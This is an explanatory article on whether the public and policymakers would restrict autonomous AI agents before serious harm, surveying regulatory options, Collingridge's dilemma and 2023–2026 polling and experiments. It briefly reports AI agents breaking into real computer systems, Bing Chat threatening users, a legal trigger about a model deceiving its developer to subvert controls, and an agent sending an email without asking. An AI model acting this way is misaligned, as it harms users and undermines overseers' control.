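# Would the public and policymakers restrict autonomous AI before it does serious harm?

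## What does it mean to restrict AI before serious harm?

Restricting an artificial intelligence (AI) system means putting a binding limit on building, releasing or using it. Governments restrict cars, medicines and power stations, and in many cases they began only after people had died. It is an open question in AI governance whether citizens and legislators would limit AI systems that act on their own before those systems have killed anyone or caused large losses. The question became practical in July 2026, when AI agents broke into real computer systems without causing mass harm.

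The answer depends partly on which restriction is proposed. Someone who wants companies to publish their safety tests and someone who wants all development stopped can both tell a pollster that AI needs more rules. The public and lawmakers may disagree, and either group may accept a limit on AI in hospitals but reject the same limit in offices. The answer also depends on what counts as harm, and on whether an alarming event that hurts nobody is reason enough to act.

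### Agents, harm and warnings

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools or machines, without a person approving each step. For example, a chatbot asked for flights to Lisbon gives a list, while an agent given the same request and a card number compares the fares, fills in the forms, pays, and might also book the hotel.

Researchers and companies define AI agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI's is based on accomplishing tasks independently for a user, and Anthropic's on a language model directing its own processes and use of tools. A law that used either definition could miss systems that the other covers. Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the user's role: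 operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's abilities, so a legislator could in principle restrict an agent's autonomy without reducing its abilities.

Serious harm means deaths, grave injuries, or losses large enough to disrupt essential services or many people's livelihoods. Examples include a faulty heater that kills a family and a waterworks breakdown that leaves a town without water for a week. The definition excludes a wrong hotel booking, as well as lesser harms that people reasonably resent, such as petty fraud or a leaked address, because the question is whether governments act before the worst outcomes, and they already have plenty of rules about the lesser ones.

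A warning shot is an event that reveals a larger future danger but does far less harm than that danger would. Writers on AI use the phrase in two senses. In the broad sense, any alarming event counts, even a test result. An electrician who finds a scorched wire behind a socket has had a warning shot in this sense, though there was no fire. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes close to this usage when it discusses major events that raise more alarm about AI. In the narrow sense, the event must be a disaster of limited size, such as a fire that guts one flat and reveals the same bad wiring throughout the building. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race between AI developers, uses the narrow sense and compares such an event to the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident.

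If a "warning" means a disaster with deaths, any restriction that follows one comes after serious harm. Only warnings in the broad sense leave time for restrictions before serious harm, and people disagree about whether those warnings persuade anyone to act.

A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, at least partly by chance. For example, a driver looks down at a phone, drifts into the oncoming lane and finds it empty. A near miss becomes a warning shot only when someone notices it and takes it as a sign of worse to come, which won't happen if the driver tells nobody. People can also easily disagree afterwards about the role of chance. If the car's steering assistant had pulled it back into its lane, the driver might well conclude that the car was safe.

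### A ladder of responses

Governments and companies can respond to a risky technology in many ways short of forbidding it. The table lists nine, from weakest to strongest, for a company that has a new agent ready.

| Response | What it means for the company |
|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | It announces safety measures and may later drop them |
| Disclosure | It must publish what it knows, such as test results, and may release the agent whatever they show |
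| Incident reporting | It must tell an authority when something goes wrong |
| Audit | It must let someone check its practices against a standard |
| Liability | It must pay for damage that the agent causes |
| Required human approval | A person must agree to specified actions before the agent takes them |
| Licence | It may not release the agent until an authority permits it |
| Ban on a use | It may not supply agents for a named purpose |
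| Pause in development | It may not train more capable systems for a time |

Most of what companies do about AI risk belongs in the first row. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models improve. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some of the practices into law.

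A company can meet legal duties to disclose information, report incidents and undergo audits and still release whatever it likes, so these duties need not be restrictions. An audit restricts a company only if failing it blocks the release. Reporting duties often apply only after the harm they might help prevent. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) compares the European Union's AI Act with SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, and finds that both mostly require harm to have occurred before an incident must be reported. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) is a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The only trigger that clearly requires no confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. Many near misses would therefore not reach any authority.

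Liability also comes after the damage, though the prospect of a large bill can make a company careful in advance. This deterrent is much weaker when the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

On this ladder, required human approval is the first measure that limits what an agent may do. How tight the limit is depends on how the rule is written. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out five levels. An agent at the third level needs approval for its actions unless they are reversible or their effects can be mitigated, while one at the fourth pursues open-ended tasks within fixed constraints, without supervision of individual steps. People are also imperfect checkers. Bengio and colleagues call the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny "automation bias", and a clerk who approves two hundred requests a day may soon be approving them by habit.

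A licence puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that its product is acceptable, whereas a duty to report leaves the authority to find the danger. Licensing is close to the precautionary principle. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) explains that this principle supports intervention before harm has fully appeared and often requires those who want to do something risky to prove first that it is safe.

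*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, describes bans as historically more effective but difficult, because someone must specify the harm to avoid. A ban on military AI in nuclear command seems to be gaining support, perhaps because that harm needs little explaining. A pause is easiest to impose where the state pays for the work, as when the United States withheld funds from experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible. Private companies build the leading AI models, so a government would need to pass a law to pause that work, rather than just withhold funds.

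The order of the rungs is rough, since a ban on one military use costs most companies nothing, while strict liability could close a business. Still, whether people would restrict AI depends on which restriction is meant. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced models, and the state later adopted SB 53, which imposes reporting duties. An observer could cite California as proof that politicians will act before a disaster or as proof that they will not. Washington is similarly ambiguous after the elections of November 2026. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects members who want heavy regulation to face the veto of an administration that prefers light regulation, and recommends light rules aimed at core concerns.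 Both camps could vote for a bill called an AI safety act and still disagree about every rung above disclosure.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The difficulty of choosing when to act predates AI. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs his argument, people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know the effects exist or are coming while they can still change the technology. This seldom happens, because when a technology is new and easy to change, people know too little about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

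His example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the smog or the lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but other technologies had come to depend on the car. Controlling a mature technology is hard and expensive because changing it means changing those other technologies too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests the dilemma against some forty years of experience, adds a political cause: people and firms who profit from a technology resist controls on it. For example, an office that has handed its bookings and payments to AI agents and let the staff go will not welcome a rule that brings back human approval.

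Collingridge still saw ways to control technology, including keeping several technical options open and managing a technology's entrenchment. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. The remedies share the idea of a corrigible decision, one whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct at low cost. The idea applies to rules as well as machines. A licensing law that expires after three years unless the legislature renews it is more corrigible than one with no end date.

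Croy objected that corrigibility costs money, and that early in a technology's development nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, no one could have priced the monitoring of it either. He answered his own objection by arguing that foresight is a matter of degree. The electric car of 1990 was a new product, yet its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

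Experience partly supports him. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, governments have often managed new technologies well when the mechanism of harm was familiar, as when a new kind of factory emits known pollutants. They have also managed some poorly understood dangers where control was strong, as in nuclear power, which has few sites and expert operators. The article classes AI as a weakly defined technology, meaning that one name covers many capabilities and uses. This variety makes the risks hard to know, and it makes rules likely to hit the wrong target or easy to evade. Autonomous agents seem to fit this description, although some of the harm they could do, such as breaking into computers, is of a kind that existing law addresses.

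### Waiting for evidence or acting first

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to harm. The case for waiting is that legislators who write rules for systems they barely understand may forbid harmless uses while missing harmful ones, and may delay medical or scientific uses that would have helped people. Early rules can also be hard to undo. Collingridge's reasoning about technologies applies to regulations too, because agencies, consultants and established firms adapt to a rule and then have reasons to keep it.

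*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticizes this position but collects its main statements. Newsom defended his veto by saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new regulatory regime until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any estimate of catastrophic risk, arguing that there are no past cases to calibrate it against.

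Casper and colleagues reply that requiring strong evidence before regulating can keep that evidence from being gathered. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company patched the product but never published an account of what had gone wrong, and no rule required it to. A clean record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation.

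That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels proved right and a fair test would also count false alarms. The point about Bing Chat still holds, since a company has little reason to publish its own embarrassments whether or not the underlying danger is real.

Much of the disagreement is about whether restricting AI too early or too late is the easier mistake to repair. People who would wait expect AI failures to start small and regulation to be hard to remove. Those who would act first think a bad rule can be repealed, but fear that a disaster, or an economy's dependence on unsafe agents, cannot be undone. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* gives some support for acting first. It argues that where AI is tightly connected to other systems, one failure can cascade through those systems, and that policymakers may have to decide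 on incomplete information.

The two camps are closer on lighter measures than their language suggests. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticise at length, demand strong evidence only for "highly committal" policy. They favour incident reporting and monitoring, but leave open whether regulators should require them. Casper and colleagues mostly want duties that would bring risks to light. The demand for proof of harm affects licences, bans and pauses most.

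### Four kinds of evidence

Polls are the most direct way to learn what people want from their governments. Their main weakness is that respondents can support a policy without giving anything up. Someone may favour a strict limit on AI when an interviewer mentions it but never think of it when voting, so a large majority can support a limit even when the issue has low salience, meaning that people give it little weight compared with other issues.

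Experiments give better evidence about causes. In a survey experiment, researchers show different information to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. A conjoint experiment is a type of survey experiment in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects their choices. But researchers usually measure reactions only minutes after people read a paragraph on a screen. In politics, the same people would also hear from the policy's opponents, and they might forget the paragraph over the following months.

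The history of past technologies records real decisions by governments that had something to lose. But the cases are few, each differs from AI in important ways, and they are hard to interpret. If a government restricted a technology and no disaster followed, the restriction may have worked, the danger may never have existed, or everyone may have been lucky. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes this point about nuclear power and other rare dangers, where a low death toll over a few decades does not show whether the risk was under control.

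The events of 2026 are the only evidence about autonomous agents that damaged real systems while legislators were watching. They were a single cluster of incidents within a few months, in an American election year and amid a stream of other AI news. Nobody can observe what the same legislators would have done if the agents had stayed inside their test environments.

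## How much autonomy do people accept from AI?

Many Americans use AI, but few would let it make important decisions about people on its own. In an online survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026, 27% said they used AI every day, and fewer than one in ten would let it decide without human supervision who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for a medical procedure. The Rutgers University researchers who ran the survey, published as *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, filled quotas for age, gender, race and region instead of choosing people at random, so it is less certain that the results match the whole population than it would be with a random sample.

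Other polls from 2026 cover more domains. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed adults about driverless cars. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, surveyed 1,397 randomly selected adults by telephone on 19–23 March. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned the polling company Morning Consult to question 1,976 adults online about military AI on 25 February, and published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). In April and May, Johns Hopkins University asked how far people trust AI with particular jobs.

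| Domain | Question | Answers | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car? | 7% extremely or very, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all | Pew Research Center |
| Medicine | If AI were proven more accurate at reading scans, whom would you rely on? | 3% AI alone, 14% a human alone, 81% both | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Courts | How much do you trust AI to decide a court case? | 81% little or not at all | Johns Hopkins |
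| Parole | What part may AI play in the decision? | Under 10% final call, 26% assistance only | Rutgers University |
| Hiring | What part may AI play in the decision? | Under 10% final call, 34% assistance only | Rutgers University |
| Supervision | Would you take a job where an AI program assigned your tasks and set your schedule? | 15% willing, 80% unwilling | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Loans | What part may AI play in the decision? | Under 10% final call | Rutgers University |
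| Weapons | Should the US develop AI-controlled weapons? | 21% develop and deploy, 49% research only, 13% not even research | ITIF |

The rows are only roughly comparable because some pollsters asked about comfort, and others about trust, willingness or permission. A person can trust a self-driving car to drive well, for example, and still feel uncomfortable riding in it.

Only 5% of adults had ever ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center, so most answers about them are also guesses about an unfamiliar experience. In the Johns Hopkins survey, 76% placed little or no trust in AI to drive, and large majorities wanted a right to a human. Opinion of AI's competence has improved somewhat. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who say AI does worse than people fell between 2023 and 2026 by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five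 for medical advice. More people now think AI does these things about as well as a person, but hardly more think it does them better. Opinion of AI's hiring recommendations did not change.

Quinnipiac's question about scans is unusually informative because it removed the common objection that AI makes mistakes. Even when asked to suppose that the AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human, almost nobody wanted to rely on it alone. But Quinnipiac did not tell respondents about the drawbacks of choosing "both", which are that a second reader takes time and money and that a doctor might overrule the AI when it was right.

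Answers about weapons depend heavily on the wording. In the ITIF poll, only 21% wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, but 71% agreed that the country should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies, even if it never deployed them. In a University of Maryland survey that had respondents weigh arguments for and against, 74% favoured a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81% in 2024. Someone could consistently hold both views, since a treaty would also bind the enemies who are the reason for the research. Quinnipiac found 36% in favour of the military using AI to select targets and 51% against. That is more support than ITIF found for deployment, perhaps because Quinnipiac did not say whether an officer would approve each target. When Morning Consult asked about this directly for ITIF, 79% said that a human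 should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with Democrats and Republicans agreeing at the same rate.

### Handing over everyday tasks

People are more relaxed about tasks that they would hand over themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July. They wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, such as booking travel or managing subscriptions, and showed each person one from each area. For the main question, people supposed that an AI system could handle the whole task and rated how much of it they would hand over, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), with 2 for a moderate amount.

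Travel had the highest average (2.40), followed by communication (2.37), learning (2.26), household management (2.09) and personal finance (2.07). Work (1.96), physical health (1.95) and creative projects (1.93) were slightly below the midpoint. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest average (1.51), and nearly a third of the answers in that category were "none".

Averages hide some disagreement. In personal finance, 17% of answers gave AI the whole task and 19% gave it none, so the average there does not mean that most people want AI to handle half of their finances. Across all nine areas, 15% of answers gave AI the whole task and 16% gave it none.

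These results probably overstate what the general public would accept. Everyone in the sample had used AI, 62% felt positive about it, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable. The question was also based on the assumption that the AI could do the job. Even so, participants on average trusted a human worker (3.41 out of 5) or a human-AI team (3.43) more than an AI agent working alone (3.02).

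### Where software developers draw the line

Programmers are a useful comparison because they already work with capable agents every day. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 professional developers at Microsoft. The survey used a five-level scale, adapted from older research on automation, that separates doing the work from deciding whether the result takes effect. This scale is different from the five user roles that Feng and colleagues distinguish.

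| Level | What the AI does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Nothing | Decides and does the work |
| 2. Decision support | Suggests | Decides and does the work |
| 3. Consensual | Produces the work | Must approve it before it takes effect |
| 4. Monitored | Decides and acts | May veto |
| 5. Full automation | Decides and acts | Little or nothing |

The developers described in their own words where they wanted AI to play its biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models then used fixed rules to assign each of 1,535 answers a level on the scale, and a level counted if at least two models agreed. Two researchers checked a sample and came to nearly the same results.

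Most answers (74%) accepted nothing above level 3, while 10% accepted level 4 and 16% accepted level 5. The sorting favoured lower levels, because any mention of refusal or required approval set the level before signs of greater autonomy were considered, and answers that fell between two levels went to the lower one. The sample may favour higher levels, since Microsoft encourages its staff to use AI.

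How much autonomy developers accepted also depended on the task. The typical developer let AI produce work subject to approval for coding, testing and infrastructure, but wanted only suggestions for design, planning, mentoring and communication. Compared with ordinary development work, the odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were 67% greater for testing, security and code review, and 67% lower for mentoring, communication and similar work. Developers often described AI testing as an extra safeguard, while several rejected AI mentoring altogether because they thought people should mentor each other.

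### Keeping the final say

When asked about AI in banking, the military and programming, people would let it do some or much of the work but want a person to make the decision. In the Rutgers survey, more than three times as many respondents would let AI assist with hiring as would let it make the final decision. Most of Microsoft's developers accepted AI-written code, provided they approved it first.

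Participants in the delegation study also described how they wanted AI to do the tasks. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this preference "bounded autonomy", meaning that the AI carries out large parts of the task and the person keeps authority over the steps that matter. Their data give limited support for it. Of 2,156 usable comments, 48% asked AI to carry out the task and 66% asked for help or collaboration (many asked for both), but only 9% explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override, though others may have assumed they could always say no. These figures exclude people who wanted no AI at all, because they weren't shown the question.

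People showed most clearly that they wanted a final say when they watched an agent act. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. One task was to have it write and send an email to a professor. All 20 complained that the agent had sent the email without asking first, although they generally rated the text as adequate or good. One student thought it should have paused for review even though they had told it to send the email.

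The researchers called this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the person accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent did it without permission. Better performance would not prevent it. For example, a user may never forgive an agent for writing and sending a resignation letter unasked, even if the letter is perfect.

This preference is closest to required human approval among the possible government responses. But people who want to check their own agent may not want a law requiring everyone else to do the same. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 US adults about chatbots and robots in homes and hospitals, including one that raises an alert when an elderly parent falls. Participants were far more willing for such agents to exist for other people than to use them personally. Polls on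 personal comfort may therefore exaggerate how much people want to restrict other people's use of AI.

### Why the limits differ

Differences in stakes may not explain why people want more automation in some domains than in others, even though a bad travel booking wastes money and a bad parole decision can keep someone in prison. When Wheeler and colleagues compared the factors statistically, neither concern about privacy nor how much people thought a task affected their own identity or the well-being of others predicted how much automation they wanted. Choudhuri and colleagues likewise found no link with how valuable a developer considered a task.

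Stakes may still matter. The delegation study held trust in the AI constant, and trust was by far the strongest predictor. Each extra point of trust went with about half a point more automation. If people trust AI less when more is at stake, holding trust constant hides much of the effect of the stakes. Trust also explains little by itself, because trusting an agent with a task is nearly the same attitude as wanting it to do the task.

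Whether people can undo an AI's action may matter more to them than how much is at stake. The students most wanted the agent to seek approval for the email, which scored 4.65 out of 5. Checking which file to submit for a grade was meant to have the highest stakes, but it scored 2.40, the lowest of the five tasks. The students could verify the agent's choice of file before submitting anything, whereas the email had already reached the professor. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that, with 20 students and five tasks, they could not separate the effect of irreversibility from that of another person seeing the result. Their evidence does suggest that high stakes alone do not make people demand approval when they can still check the agent's work.

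The studies also differ in who controls the decision. Wheeler and colleagues asked people about their own tasks, which they could take back from an agent that disappointed them. The Rutgers researchers asked about decisions that employers, banks and parole boards make about other people. An applicant rejected by an AI did not choose it and cannot dismiss it. This may explain why many people would let an agent handle their travel plans, while about half (45% to 54%) would keep AI out of hiring, lending, admissions, parole and medical priority entirely. The explanation is still a guess, because no study has yet compared people's views of the same decision from both positions.

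Some people are reluctant to give AI autonomy for reasons unrelated to danger. Participants who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less automation. Developers who identified strongly with a task were less willing to let AI make decisions without their approval, and those who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. These motives give people reasons to limit their own use of AI, but only weak reasons to restrict anyone else's.

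In the developer study, the type of task, the developers' attitudes to it and their personal traits together explained only 7% of the variation in how much autonomy they accepted from AI. The figure rose to 49% once the model allowed for lasting differences between individuals. Two developers with the same experience and the same task may accept quite different levels of autonomy, and researchers do not yet know why.

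### Does using AI make people more tolerant?

People who have used AI for a task tend to want it to do more of that task. Wheeler and colleagues found a difference of 0.16 points on their five-point scale after adjusting for other factors, and developers with more AI experience also accepted higher levels of autonomy. If using AI makes people more tolerant of its autonomy, public resistance may fade as agents spread, and governments that wait to set limits would then face less demand for them.

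Comfort with AI could also lead people to use it. Both studies surveyed each person only once, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Light use also doesn't seem to be enough to win people over. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* reports a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, in which 34% of heavy users took a negative view of AI's impact, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Worry is common even among the most frequent users. In the Rutgers study, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

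Polling over time gives little support to the idea that adoption soon makes the public comfortable with AI. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, but confidence that AI would act in the public interest barely moved from 46%. Quinnipiac also found that the share using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, while trust in the information it gives hardly changed. Bad news about AI could have offset any trust gained through use, and general trust is not the same as willingness to delegate.

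Using AI can also make people more cautious. Wheeler and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperformed humans. After using OpenClaw, 14 of the 20 students rated it more capable than an ordinary chatbot and 18 rated it riskier. The effect of using an agent probably depends on what happens to the user. Researchers could measure this effect by giving agents to randomly chosen people for several months, then comparing the limits they would put on agents with those chosen by people who had none.

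### What people do when nobody asks

People rely on AI more than their stated trust in it suggests. Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 adults on 27–30 May for Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). More than a quarter said they had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the previous week, and about as many had used AI for medical information. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% used AI to research topics, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time.

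These figures are about AI answers, and a person who follows an answer without checking it still takes the action themselves. Letting an agent pay a bill or delete files without approval gives up more control. Records of how often users turn off an agent's approval requests, or accept them unread, would test people's stated limits more directly than another poll. But the people who adopt agents first are probably more tolerant of AI autonomy than the rest of the public, so these records could overstate how much the public accepts.

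The more effort a task demanded, the more willing the developers were to let AI decide without their approval, which suggests that limits on AI are likely to weaken for demanding work. One developer who loved coding would still hand it over entirely because "there is simply too much work to do". A law requiring human approval could have the same problem, since people may be most tempted to stop checking an agent where checking is hardest.

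## Do people want AI restricted before a disaster?

In July 2023, three years before the incidents of July 2026, most American voters wanted to slow AI down. YouGov polled 1,001 voters that month, and 72% wanted to slow AI development while 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll*. The poll was for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours caution, so the questions may have leaned that way. Academic researchers found similar views in other data, though. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports broad support for regulation in a nationally representative American survey from 2023, which covered measures from slowing development to banning advanced AI.

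People can want AI to slow down without supporting a particular way of doing it. In the AIPI poll, only 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI, while 14% opposed it and nearly a third took neither side.

Two surveys from 2025 asked about firmer measures. One is the University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults that also covered autonomous weapons. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives its results for AI programs that make decisions about people's health care, jobs or welfare. 79% of respondents would require these programs to pass a government test before use, which is close to requiring a licence, and 78% would let the government audit programs already in use and order companies to fix them. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed. Respondents also read arguments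 for regulation, including that it is better to prevent harm than to react afterwards, and at least 77% found each argument convincing.

The other survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covered more advanced systems. The polling firm questioned 2,000 adults in September and October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the results. Respondents read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and match skilled humans at a wide range of tasks. Of those surveyed, 56% thought companies should never build such systems, or should build them only after confirming that people can control them. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until someone proves it safe.

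Of these people, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 64% thought the danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Three national polls from September and October 2026 asked about the pace of AI in different ways. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a poll by Reuters and the polling company Ipsos. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers the third, by CBS and YouGov.

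| Pollster | Dates and sample | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Same poll | Is it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of other countries? | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
| AP-NORC | October, US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
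| AP-NORC | Same poll | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |

People can want AI development to slow down without wanting it to stop or wanting their country to fall behind. Most people in the CBS poll also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both wishes could be met if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough to give some of it up. Otherwise a government would have to choose between slowing down and staying ahead.

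Most respondents in the CBS poll feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger share feared that people would use the models to harm others. People who mainly fear misuse might be satisfied with tougher penalties for criminals who use AI, which would not restrict the autonomy of AI agents.

Democrats and Republicans disagree more about whether AI is developing too fast than about whether it should stay under human control. In an AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Most people in both parties thought it was important to keep AI under human control.

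### Did the incidents of the summer change opinion?

Only identically worded questions can show whether support for slowing AI has changed. In the 2023 AIPI poll, conducted by YouGov, 72% of voters chose slower AI development over faster. In the 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of adults said a slowdown would be good, and about a third gave no opinion. The difference may not reflect a change in opinion, because the polls asked different questions of different groups.

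Reuters/Ipsos polls have repeatedly asked since March 2026 whether AI has a positive or negative effect on society. The share answering "negative" rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far, but that rise is too small to distinguish from chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points either way. If the August sample was about as large, the margin for the change is about 4 points (3 × √2), because both polls have sampling error. Two such polls would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six even if nobody had changed their mind.

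The August and September polls are also badly timed for testing whether the incidents changed opinion. AI agents broke into real systems in July, so people who answered in August could already have heard about it. Any real change between August and September would more likely reflect later news. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears that AI might wipe out humanity. Large AI companies were also asking for slower development, and 69% of those polled said they had followed that story. A proper test would compare poll results from before July with those from August.

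University of Maryland researchers asked the same questions in March 2024 and in the summer of 2025. Support for a government test went from 81% to 79%, for audits from 77% to 78%, and for making companies disclose how they trained their AI from 72% to 74%, even though AI improved a great deal in those months. This suggests that such opinions usually move slowly, so a lasting jump of even five points after July would have been notable. The Reuters/Ipsos figures show no sign of one.

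The incidents could still have strengthened the views of people who already thought AI harmful in June, but this question doesn't measure strength of feeling. The share who thought AI harmful did have room to grow, because half of the September respondents were unsure about AI's effect on society or gave no answer.

### Choosing between safety and innovation

A conjoint experiment gives better evidence of what people want from regulation. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, seven months before the incidents. They first asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, with India lowest (4.77), China highest (5.59) and the United States at 5.40.

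Each person then chose between two regulatory proposals nine times. Three pairs concerned AI in the workplace, three concerned policing and three concerned warfare. The proposals differed in up to three features, which a computer set at random.

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
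| Who writes the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | International | National |

People picked proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time. The other two features mattered much less. People picked rules written by governments about 3 percentage points more often than rules written by firms, and they picked international rules over national ones by about the same margin.

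The 12 points understate the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim and people had to decide on other grounds. Where the aims differed, the averages imply that people chose the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time, a clear majority but much smaller than in most polls. For comparison, people chose whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time, which suggests that many had no firm view of the two texts. Random assignment keeps this habit from distorting the results.

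Respondents preferred safety to innovation in all three domains. This preference was strongest in Britain and Germany and weakest in India and China, where the difference could be due to chance. Support for government authority was less widespread. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents generally preferred international rules, but those in the United States and China, the countries that lead in AI, did not.

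People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, leaned further towards safety, while people on the left and right hardly differed. Bullock and colleagues also found that people who perceived more risk were more likely to support restrictions. An incident could therefore raise support for limits if it made AI seem riskier, but hearing about an incident might not have that effect.

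Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elite respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with people who had none of these. The effect of a safety aim was 8.5 points weaker among the elite. Legislators and their advisers mostly belong to this group, so they may feel less urgency about safety than the people they represent. However, elite respondents favored government authority more than others did.

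The experiment provides little evidence about how strict people think the rules should be. Both proposals in every pair were for some kind of regulation, and respondents who chose safety may have had in mind a ban or a law that makes companies publish their tests, since either could strengthen people's safety.

### Why large majorities can mislead

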